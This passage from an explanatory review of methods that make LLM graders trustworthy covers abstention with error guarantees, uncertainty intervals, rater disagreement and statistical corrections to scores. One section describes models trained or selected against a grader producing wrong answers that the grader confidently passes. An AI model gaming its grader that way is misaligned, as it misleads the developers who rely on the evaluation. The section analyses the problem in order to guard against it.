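The researchers tested the chain on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on two sets of chatbot answers (ChatArena and Auto-J). They used 500 labelled items for calibration (392 for Auto-J), set δ to 10%, and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table combines results from the paper with Jung and colleagues' figures for average and worst agreement with the human label.

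| Data | Target agreement | Coverage | Average agreement | Agreement in the worst run | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 91% | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 86% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 82% | 79.3% | 90.2% |

About 90% of runs met the target, as expected from the choice of δ, and the worst runs missed it by less than 1.5 points. Without abstention, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 78% of the time on ChatArena and 63% on Auto-J.

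Simpler rules did much worse. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the ChatArena target in 0.1% of runs. Another rule chose the most lenient cut-off at which GPT-4's observed agreement met the target, without allowing for chance, and succeeded in 54% of runs.

The chain can also save money. With one simulated annotator, it covered 60.9% of ChatArena at 0.66 times the cost of calling GPT-4 once per item. With five, it covered 63.2%, but at 2.85 times that cost. The guarantee holds in both cases, because a worse confidence score only reduces coverage.

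On ChatArena, the system tended to abstain on items where annotators disagreed more. An average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on the items it declined to grade, compared with 90.2% on those it graded. The two groups barely differed in the answers' relative length or shared wording, so the system seems to have detected contested items rather than superficial features.

### SCOPE

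A grader that favours whichever answer comes first can be confident and wrong. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, a preprint from February, therefore present each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities, as in the check described in the section on measurement. They convert the averaged probability that A is better, p̄, into an uncertainty score called entropy:

s = −[p̄ × ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) × ln(1 − p̄)]

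The score is 0 when the grader is certain and 0.69 when p̄ is 50%. Accepting all verdicts with a score of at most 0.20 is the same as accepting all those with an averaged confidence of at least 95%.

In tests with two Qwen models, this score ranked right verdicts above wrong ones better than simulated annotators did on all three benchmarks. For the 14-billion-parameter model on MT-Bench, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.60 for simulated annotators, and it used two calls per item instead of five. The comparison somewhat favours SCOPE's score, because SCOPE scored the simulated annotators by counting votes, which is coarser than averaging probabilities as Jung and colleagues did.

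SCOPE also replaces the Clopper-Pearson test with a more lenient rule. It chooses the highest uncertainty cut-off at which

(w + 1)/m ≤ α

Under SCOPE, the observed error rate must stay within the limit even after the developer adds one imaginary error. With a limit of 10% and 200 accepted verdicts, SCOPE allows up to 19 errors, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence allows only 12.

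The rule is more lenient because its guarantee is weaker. SCOPE is designed to keep the error rate within the limit on average over all the labelled samples a developer might have drawn. A particular sample may lead to a worse cut-off, and no δ limits how often this happens.

The preprint's proof does not establish even this weaker guarantee. It treats the labelled items and the new item as interchangeable after the developer has chosen the cut-off, but only the labelled items influenced that choice. Suppose a grader is wrong 11% of the time, whatever its uncertainty score, and the limit is 10%. The ten labelled verdicts with the lowest uncertainty will all be right 31% of the time (0.89^10), and at least one cut-off then satisfies SCOPE's rule. Whenever SCOPE accepts new verdicts, 11% of them will be wrong, so the average error rate is also above the limit.

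The rule kept the average error rate below the limit in the experiments, where uncertainty did help to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The researchers used 2,000 pairs from each benchmark, half of them for calibration, and averaged the results over 1,000 splits. With a limit of 10%, average error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual splits probably exceeded the limit. The table shows coverage.

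| Grader | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 59% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 89% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% | 98% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 94% | 58% |

The paper's main comparison is with a simple cut-off that covered only 10% of MT-Bench with the smallest grader. That cut-off used token probabilities from a single order, so the increase in coverage from 10% to 25% probably comes from averaging the two orders rather than from the calibration rule.

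### Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain

Both of these methods predict preferences. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, posted in August, instead have a grader decide whether a short factual answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. If the grader is unsure, the software searches the web before giving up:

1. The grader returns "True" or "False" from its own knowledge. The software accepts the verdict if its entropy is at or below a first cut-off.
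2. Otherwise, the software searches for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the grader judge again.
3. The software accepts the new verdict if its entropy is at or below a second cut-off, and abstains if it is not.

In one example, a 14-billion-parameter grader first accepted Steve Carell as the voice of a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, calling it "a well-documented fact". After a search, it rejected the answer because the actor was Johnny Depp.

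To calibrate the system, the developer runs both stages on every labelled item and tries every pair of cut-offs. The developer then chooses the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the Clopper-Pearson bound within the limit. The bound applies to any fixed pair because the two cut-offs together define which verdicts the software accepts.

The researchers used 2,000 questions from each of four sets, half of them for calibration. They set δ to 5% and ran the test on 100 random splits. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B grading its own answers with an error limit of 20%. The last column gives results after a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs tried.

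| Questions | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Average error rate with search | Coverage with search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

The main results do not include the correction, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them. With 1,000 calibration items there can be up to a million pairs of cut-offs, and dividing δ by a million makes the test much harder to pass. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts, and note that error rates stayed within the limit without it. But the published rates are averages, with a spread of one or two points between splits, so a few individual runs may have exceeded 20%. Testing the chosen pair on separate labelled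 items would remove the need for the correction.

Some of the extra coverage comes from the change of prompt rather than the search results. In a control experiment, the researchers used the second prompt but left the space for search results empty. On HotpotQA, this raised coverage from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% with real results. The paper's text gives coverage without search as at most 7%, which contradicts its own table. The second prompt differs from the first in several ways, including an instruction to use "best judgment" when the results are inconclusive, so a developer should try other prompts before paying for searches.

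A better uncertainty score can also raise coverage. With a stricter error limit of 10%, the system could accept only 4% of the HotpotQA verdicts when it used entropy as the score. Using a small add-on to the model, trained to predict whether the verdict was right, raised this to 44%.

Web results change over time, which could invalidate the calibration. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two of the question sets about three months later and found that fewer than half of the top pages were the same. With the old cut-offs, average error rates stayed within every limit tested, and coverage changed by at most 6 points.

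### Intervals for numerical scores

Limiting the share of wrong verdicts is less useful for scores from 1 to 5, because a score can be slightly or badly wrong. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses conformal prediction to calculate a range for each score. The ranges are meant to contain the human score for a chosen share of items, such as 90%.

In the simplest version, the developer measures the difference between the grader's score and the human score on each labelled item, then sorts these differences by size. With 99 labelled items and a target of 90% of intervals containing the human score, the developer takes the 90th smallest difference. If it is 0.8 and the grader gives a new item 3.6, the interval runs from 2.8 to 4.4. If the new item resembles the labelled ones, its own difference is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100.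 It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case the interval contains the human score.

This version gives every item an interval of the same width. Sheng and colleagues tested nine more elaborate methods, most of which use the token probabilities of the possible scores to widen the interval when the grader is less certain. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results with R2CCP, the method they considered the best compromise. They used half of each dataset for calibration and set a target of 90%.

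| Material | Average width on a scale from 1 to 5 | Human scores inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, consistency with the source | 0.69 | 90.9% |
| News summaries, fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% |
| News summaries, relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% |
| News summaries, coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% |
| Mathematical reasoning (GSM8K) | 2.15 | 85.1% |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 2.43 | 84.7% |

The intervals for coherence cover about two thirds of the scale, so they often rule out little more than the highest and lowest scores. Moving each endpoint to the nearest possible score raised the share of human scores inside the intervals to 92.8% for coherence but only to 86.9% for mathematical reasoning.

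Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning results fell short because those datasets had only about 200 items each. But in theory the guarantee holds on average at any sample size, so a consistent shortfall over 30 random splits suggests that the intervals did not fully meet the theory's conditions.

The midpoint of the interval was also closer to the human score than the grader's own score was. For fluency, the average gap fell from 1.98 to 0.49 points. Most of this improvement came from correcting the scale, since ranking the summaries by midpoint worked only slightly better than ranking them by an average of the possible scores weighted by their token probabilities.

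Intervals can also provide an abstention rule. If the pass mark is 3, a developer could pass an item with an interval from 3.3 to 4.7 and send one with an interval from 2 to 4 to a person. However, the 90% applies to all items together, and the rule may be wrong on more than 10% of the items it decides. To limit that error rate, the developer would have to test the pass/fail rule itself with the Clopper-Pearson bound.

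### What the guarantee covers

A 10% limit on the selective error rate applies to the average across all accepted verdicts, and the rate may be much higher for some kinds of question. Suppose 80% of the accepted verdicts concern easy questions, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% concern hard ones, with an error rate of 30%. The overall rate is 10%, which meets the limit, but the rate on hard questions is three times as high. Controlling the rate for each kind of question requires a separate set of labelled items for each.

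"Error" here means disagreement with the reference label. In ChatArena, that label is one person's preference. For the factual questions in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Qwen2.5-7B produced the labels by comparing each answer with a list of accepted answers. If a method limits disagreement to 10% of the items it doesn't abstain on, and the labels are wrong on 5% of those items, the true error rate could be as high as 15%.

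The choice of label also affects coverage. With an error limit of 15% and Qwen3-14B as the grader, the system accepted 56% of the NQ-Open verdicts. Coverage fell to zero when an answer instead counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer, because this labelling marked many sound verdicts as errors.

A grader can meet any error limit by abstaining on everything, so the guarantee does not ensure that the grader will be useful. With a 5% limit, Qwen3-8B returned verdicts on 12% of TriviaQA and on practically none of the other three datasets.

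### Changed domains

The guarantee depends on new items coming from the same source as the labelled ones. If hard questions in the example above rise from 20% to 50% of the accepted verdicts, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 17.5%, even though the grader is no less accurate on either hard or easy questions.

Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and grading answers from others. The target still held in more than 90% of runs, but coverage fell from 63% to 55% at a target of 85%, and from 48% to 32% at a target of 90%. This is reassuring for developers who want to grade a newly released model. But the questions came from the same collection, so the test does not show what would happen if a developer calibrated on casual conversations and graded legal advice. Afrin and Shihab's tests of borrowed corrections suggest that this would often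 go wrong.

Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers. *SCOPE* lists changes in benchmarks and prompts as a limitation, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* advises recalibrating after any change to the task, the grader or the model being graded.

### Small calibration sets

With a correctly applied Clopper-Pearson bound, fewer labels reduce coverage but do not weaken the guarantee. When Badshah and colleagues cut the calibration set from 1,000 items to 200, coverage on HotpotQA at a 20% error limit fell from 74% to 55%, while average error rates stayed within the limit.

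The error bound depends on how many labelled verdicts the cut-off accepts, not on how many items have labels. If a strict cut-off accepts a tenth of the items, the developer needs about 590 labelled items to obtain 59 accepted verdicts, and a single error among those 59 would raise the bound above 5%. Strict limits for several separate domains can therefore require thousands of labels.

### Answers written to please the grader

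A more serious problem arises when developers use the grader's verdicts to train the graded model or to select its answers. Verdicts often serve as training rewards, which makes any answer that the grader confidently marks "correct" more common, even if it is wrong. The same happens without training if a developer generates 50 answers to each question and keeps the one the grader scores highest. In both cases, wrong answers that the grader confidently marks "correct" are more common than in the labelled sample, and the cut-off does not remove them.

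Passing uncertain items to a stronger grader does not help here, because the first grader is not uncertain.

Badshah and colleagues acknowledge in *SCOPE* that "strategic model behaviors" may weaken the guarantee, but none of the papers on these three methods reports testing a model that had adapted to its grader. Jung and colleagues tested unfamiliar chatbots, but those chatbots had not been trained against the graders in the chain.

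Recalibrating on the model's latest answers would restore the guarantee for those answers, but a model in training keeps changing, so the labels soon go out of date. A developer can also have people check a random sample of the newly accepted verdicts. If they find no errors in 59 verdicts, the developer can use the calculation from the start of this section to certify an error rate below 5% for that batch, whatever has changed since calibration. This check also depends on the labels, so it would miss wrong answers that convince the people checking as well as the grader.

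## Items with no single right verdict, and how to count undetermined ones

The error guarantees in the previous section and every measure of calibration treat a reference label as the right verdict. When informed people disagree on an item, a grader's calibration depends on how the developer turns their ratings into a label.

Suppose that 60% of people would call each comment in a set toxic, and that a grader always answers "toxic" with 60% confidence. If the reference label is one random person's rating, the grader is right 60% of the time and perfectly calibrated. If the label is the majority verdict of three people, the grader is right about 65% of the time. With 101 people, it is right about 98% of the time and looks badly underconfident, although only the number of raters has changed.

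### Forced choices and response sets

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls an item indeterminate if a rater could reasonably give it more than one rating. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, names two causes. An instruction can be ambiguous because it lacks context, or vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

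Most rating tasks force people to choose one option even when they find two acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. For the question "Is this comment toxic?", the possible sets are "yes", "no" and both. The table shows two invented comments, each rated by 100 people. Half of those who accept both options choose "yes" when they have to pick one.

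| Number of raters who | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "yes" | 60 | 20 |
| Accept only "no" | 40 | 0 |
| Accept both | 0 | 80 |
| Choose "yes" when forced | 60 | 60 |
| Include "yes" in their response set | 60 | 100 |

The forced choices are identical, but a filter that blocks a comment when at least 70% of people consider "toxic" a reasonable description should block only the second. The forced choices can't reveal this, because

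share choosing "yes" = share accepting only "yes" + f × share accepting both

where f is how often people who accept both choose "yes". The developer observes the left side and knows none of the three quantities on the right, so infinitely many combinations fit. Asking more people makes the 60% more precise but doesn't separate the two comments.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong grader. Suppose a grader accepts the same options as people do but always chooses "no" when it accepts both. On comment 2 it would choose "no" 80% of the time, and a forced-choice test would count that as disagreement with the human majority. If it were asked for response sets instead, it would make the same filtering decision as people.

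Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as graders on 11 tasks that involved rating properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They picked the best grader by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well each pick filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Graders picked by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets. In an example from the software guide for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best grader, o3-mini, ranked fourth under the forced-choice method.

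Earlier versions of the study, first posted as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, give more detail. When a grader chose the negative option for a news summary's fluency, the estimated chance that its response set also included the positive option ranged from 10% to 53% across graders. On that task, selecting a grader by one agreement measure led to GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. On another task, selecting by forced-choice agreement led to the best grader.

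The researchers had only people's forced choices, so they simulated response sets by assuming different values of β, the chance that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. The assumed values covered the range they had measured in the models. The 31% is therefore the largest loss under assumed human behaviour, and nobody knows the true β for these raters.

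A developer can measure it. If people who choose "yes" always accept "yes", then

share accepting "yes" = share choosing "yes" + β × share choosing "no"

If β is 0.3, a comment that 60% of people call toxic would have "yes" in 72% of its response sets. In the simulations, graders selected using a β estimated from 100 ratings in both formats were almost as good as those selected using the true β. But the method assumes the same β for every item in a task. In the table, β is 0 for comment 1 and 1 for comment 2, so any single value would be wrong for at least one of them.

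### Examiners who read the rules differently

In the Thai bar-exam study mentioned earlier, the people who disagreed were each sure of one reading. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and the 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from the same materials. Under the exam's grading regulations, a right conclusion earns 0 or 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. The regulations have no rule for which range applies when a candidate reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, as happened in three answers to a question about company directors.

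| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third disputed answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average of the other twelve | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

Examiner A was less than a point stricter than the others on the remaining twelve answers, so general strictness does not explain gaps of four to seven points. The three models in the table had all the evidence and mentioned the missing section in every explanation, so neither a search nor a stronger grader would have resolved the disagreement.

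None of the 26 models consistently gave examiner A's scores. On the disputed answers, 22 averaged at least 5 points, three averaged between 3 and 5, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.3. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* concludes that models converge on the majority reading and miss the minority one. The models match the majority less closely than this suggests, because five of the nine scores in the table are 5.5, lower than any score examiners B and C gave. On the first answer, all three models called the reasoning "acceptable", a category that no examiner chose.

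Agreement among graders is thus a poor sign that an item has only one defensible verdict. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.77 for these three models and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. A developer who chose a grader by its agreement with the examiners' average would also tend to reject any grader that shared examiner A's reading. This evidence comes from one dissenting examiner and three answers to one question, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

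### What the grader should report

Suppose the pass mark for the first disputed answer is 5 points, so two examiners would pass it and one would fail it. A perfectly informed grader could report that two thirds of examiners would pass the answer, that "pass" and "fail" are both acceptable, or that it cannot determine the verdict.

A distribution over raters keeps the most information about how people disagree. The developer can also measure its calibration and Brier score on individual ratings, without inventing a single right verdict. However, "67%" could just as well come from a grader that treats the item as having one right verdict but lacks the evidence to identify it. The distribution also depends on the raters, and a different panel of three might have split differently. Averaging it can mislead too, since the examiners' average for this answer is 5.3, a score none of them would have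 given.

A response set shows that the rules permit both verdicts, which a percentage does not. It suits tasks such as toxicity, where people will keep disagreeing however carefully a developer words the instructions. The simulations by Guerdan and colleagues also support using it to choose graders. However, a grader could always return both verdicts and never be wrong, so the developer must check how often the set contains a single verdict, just as an interval for a numerical score is useful only if it is narrow. One grader's set also does not show how many people hold each view.

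"Cannot determine" is the best reply when somebody has the authority to settle the question. An exam candidate must either pass or fail, and one ruling from the Bar Council on missing citations would decide all three answers. The reply doesn't show whether raters split evenly or only one dissented, but it need not lose any other information. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. The three options then match the three possible sets of reasonable answers ("yes", "no" or both), so choosing one option conveys as much as selecting every reasonable answer. "Maybe" should be separate from the reply for missing evidence.

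None of these studies compared the three kinds of report with the same grader. A sensible default is to use "cannot determine" while the developer can still repair the rubric, and to report distributions or sets for the disagreements that remain.

### Putting undetermined verdicts into a score

Suppose a grader checks 1,000 answers from one system and returns 680 passes, 170 fails and 150 undetermined. The pass rate among the decided answers is 680/850, or 80%. The overall pass rate would be 68% (680/1,000) if every undetermined answer deserved to fail, and 83% (830/1,000) if every one deserved to pass. These bounds need no assumption about the undetermined answers, but they do require the other 850 verdicts to be right.

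Reporting only the 80% assumes that undetermined answers would pass as often as the others, which would make 120 of the 150 right. This is unlikely if graders abstain more on hard questions, as the physicians in the MedQADE study did.

A sample checked by people can replace that assumption. If people check 50 of the undetermined answers, chosen at random, and pass 15, the best estimate is that 30% of all 150 would pass. The overall rate is then (680 + 45)/1,000, or 72.5%. A two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range of about 71% to 75% for the overall rate, much narrower than 68% to 83%.

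Human checks cannot narrow the range for answers that have no single right verdict. If 50 of the 150 were like the disputed Thai essays, people could settle the other 100, but the scores under the strictest and most lenient readings would still differ by five points.

### Why dropping undetermined items distorts comparisons

Leaving out undetermined answers distorts results more when the developer compares two systems, because the grader may abstain on a different number of hard questions for each. In this invented example, two systems answer the same 700 easy and 300 hard questions. The grader abstains only on hard questions and grades the rest correctly. Undetermined answers are right as often as other answers to hard questions.

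| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate, easy questions | 90% | 88% |
| True pass rate, hard questions | 40% | 35% |
| True pass rate, all questions | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Undetermined answers | 30 | 200 |
| Pass rate among decided answers | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Lowest and highest possible pass rate | 73.8% to 76.8% | 65.1% to 85.1% |

System Y is worse on both kinds of question but scores five points higher among decided answers, because most of its answers to hard questions are undetermined and so excluded. It might be writing vague answers that the grader can't assess, and a developer who rewarded this score would encourage more of them. Counting undetermined answers as fails instead exaggerates Y's disadvantage, from three points to nearly nine. The two ranges overlap, which correctly shows that the verdicts alone cannot rank the systems.

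Comparing the systems only on questions where the grader reached a verdict on both answers removes much of the distortion, but the result mostly reflects performance on easy questions. If the ranking matters, people should check a sample of each system's undetermined answers.

A small number of missing verdicts can change the result of a close comparison. On most public platforms that rank models by people's votes, removing less than 0.3% of the ratings can change which model comes first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

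### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

The grader's firm verdicts contain errors too, and these do not simply cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs two numbers from a set of labelled answers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of right answers, the grader's pass rate, p, is on average

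p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In one of the paper's examples, the grader passes 90% of right answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. The correction for an 80% pass rate among the 850 decided answers gives (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50/0.60, or 83.3%. This raises the estimated number of right answers among them from 680 to about 708. For all 1,000 answers, the lower bound rises from 68% to about 71% and the upper bound from 83% to about 86%.

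The same grader can also overstate a system's accuracy. If half of a system's answers were right, the grader would pass 60% of them all. Its pass rate is too high when the true share of right answers is below 75% and too low when it is above. Differences between systems also shrink, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6.

The correction can include undetermined verdicts if people have labelled some of those answers too. The developer counts "undetermined" as "not passed" and uses all the labelled answers to measure how often the grader passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. Suppose these rates are 85% and 17%. If the grader passes 680 of 1,000 answers, the estimated share of right answers is (0.68 − 0.17)/(0.85 − 0.17), or 75%, and the developer doesn't need bounds.

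Any such estimate is only as precise as the measured error rates. With 100 right and 100 wrong labelled answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 95% for the 83.3% estimate. Even with 1,000 of each, the interval would be about 10 points wide. In the smaller set, nearly three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about q₁, so further labels should go mainly to right answers. The paper's method for dividing the labelling between right and wrong answers starts with a pilot of about ten of each.

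### When the correction makes things worse

The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the measured rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this is especially dangerous when a developer measures the rates on one system's answers and reuses them for another's.

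Suppose system X is right 70% of the time and system Y 75%. The grader fails 70% of wrong answers from both, but passes 90% of X's right answers and only 80% of Y's. The raw pass rates are 72% for X and 67.5% for Y, so the worse system scores higher. Correcting both with X's error rates gives 70% and 62.5%. Y is actually 5 points better than X, but the correction increases its apparent deficit from 4.5 points to 7.5.

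Fiedler found such a reversal in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows J for two graders on each model's answers.

| Subject and grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

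In biology, both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than the other model's, and Mistral Large was hardly better than chance. One comparison that reused error rates across the two models showed a confident advantage for the less accurate one. A grader's bias towards its own model family can't fully explain the difference in grading accuracy, because Mistral Large belongs to neither model's family.

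Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the developer should not share error rates. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, particularly when the systems are nearly tied. The check requires labelled answers from both systems, which reduces the labour that sharing saves.

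An alternative called PPI++ always uses labels from the system under test. It starts from the human pass rate on the labelled answers and adjusts it by the change in the grader's pass rate:

estimate = human pass rate, labelled answers + λ × (grader's pass rate, new answers − grader's pass rate, labelled answers)

If people pass 84% of the labelled answers and the grader passes 81% of those and 80% of the new ones, the estimate with λ at 1 is 83%. The developer usually chooses λ to reduce the variance. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed reliable as J fell and as the grader's error rates diverged between systems. But Lee and colleagues show that it can become biased when the new answers differ in kind from the labelled ones, while their own correction still holds if the grader's two error rates stay the same. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the developer expects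 the grader's error rates or the kind of answers to change.

Both methods need a right verdict for every labelled answer. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure resolves their disagreements. Guerdan and colleagues warn in earlier versions of their study that corrections based on forced-choice labels carry over the labels' faults. On the disputed Thai essays, a grader that awards a pass is right by examiner B's reading and wrong by examiner A's, so its measured error rates depend on whose labels the developer uses. If a rubric doesn't settle such a question, the developer can calculate the corrected score under each reading and report both.
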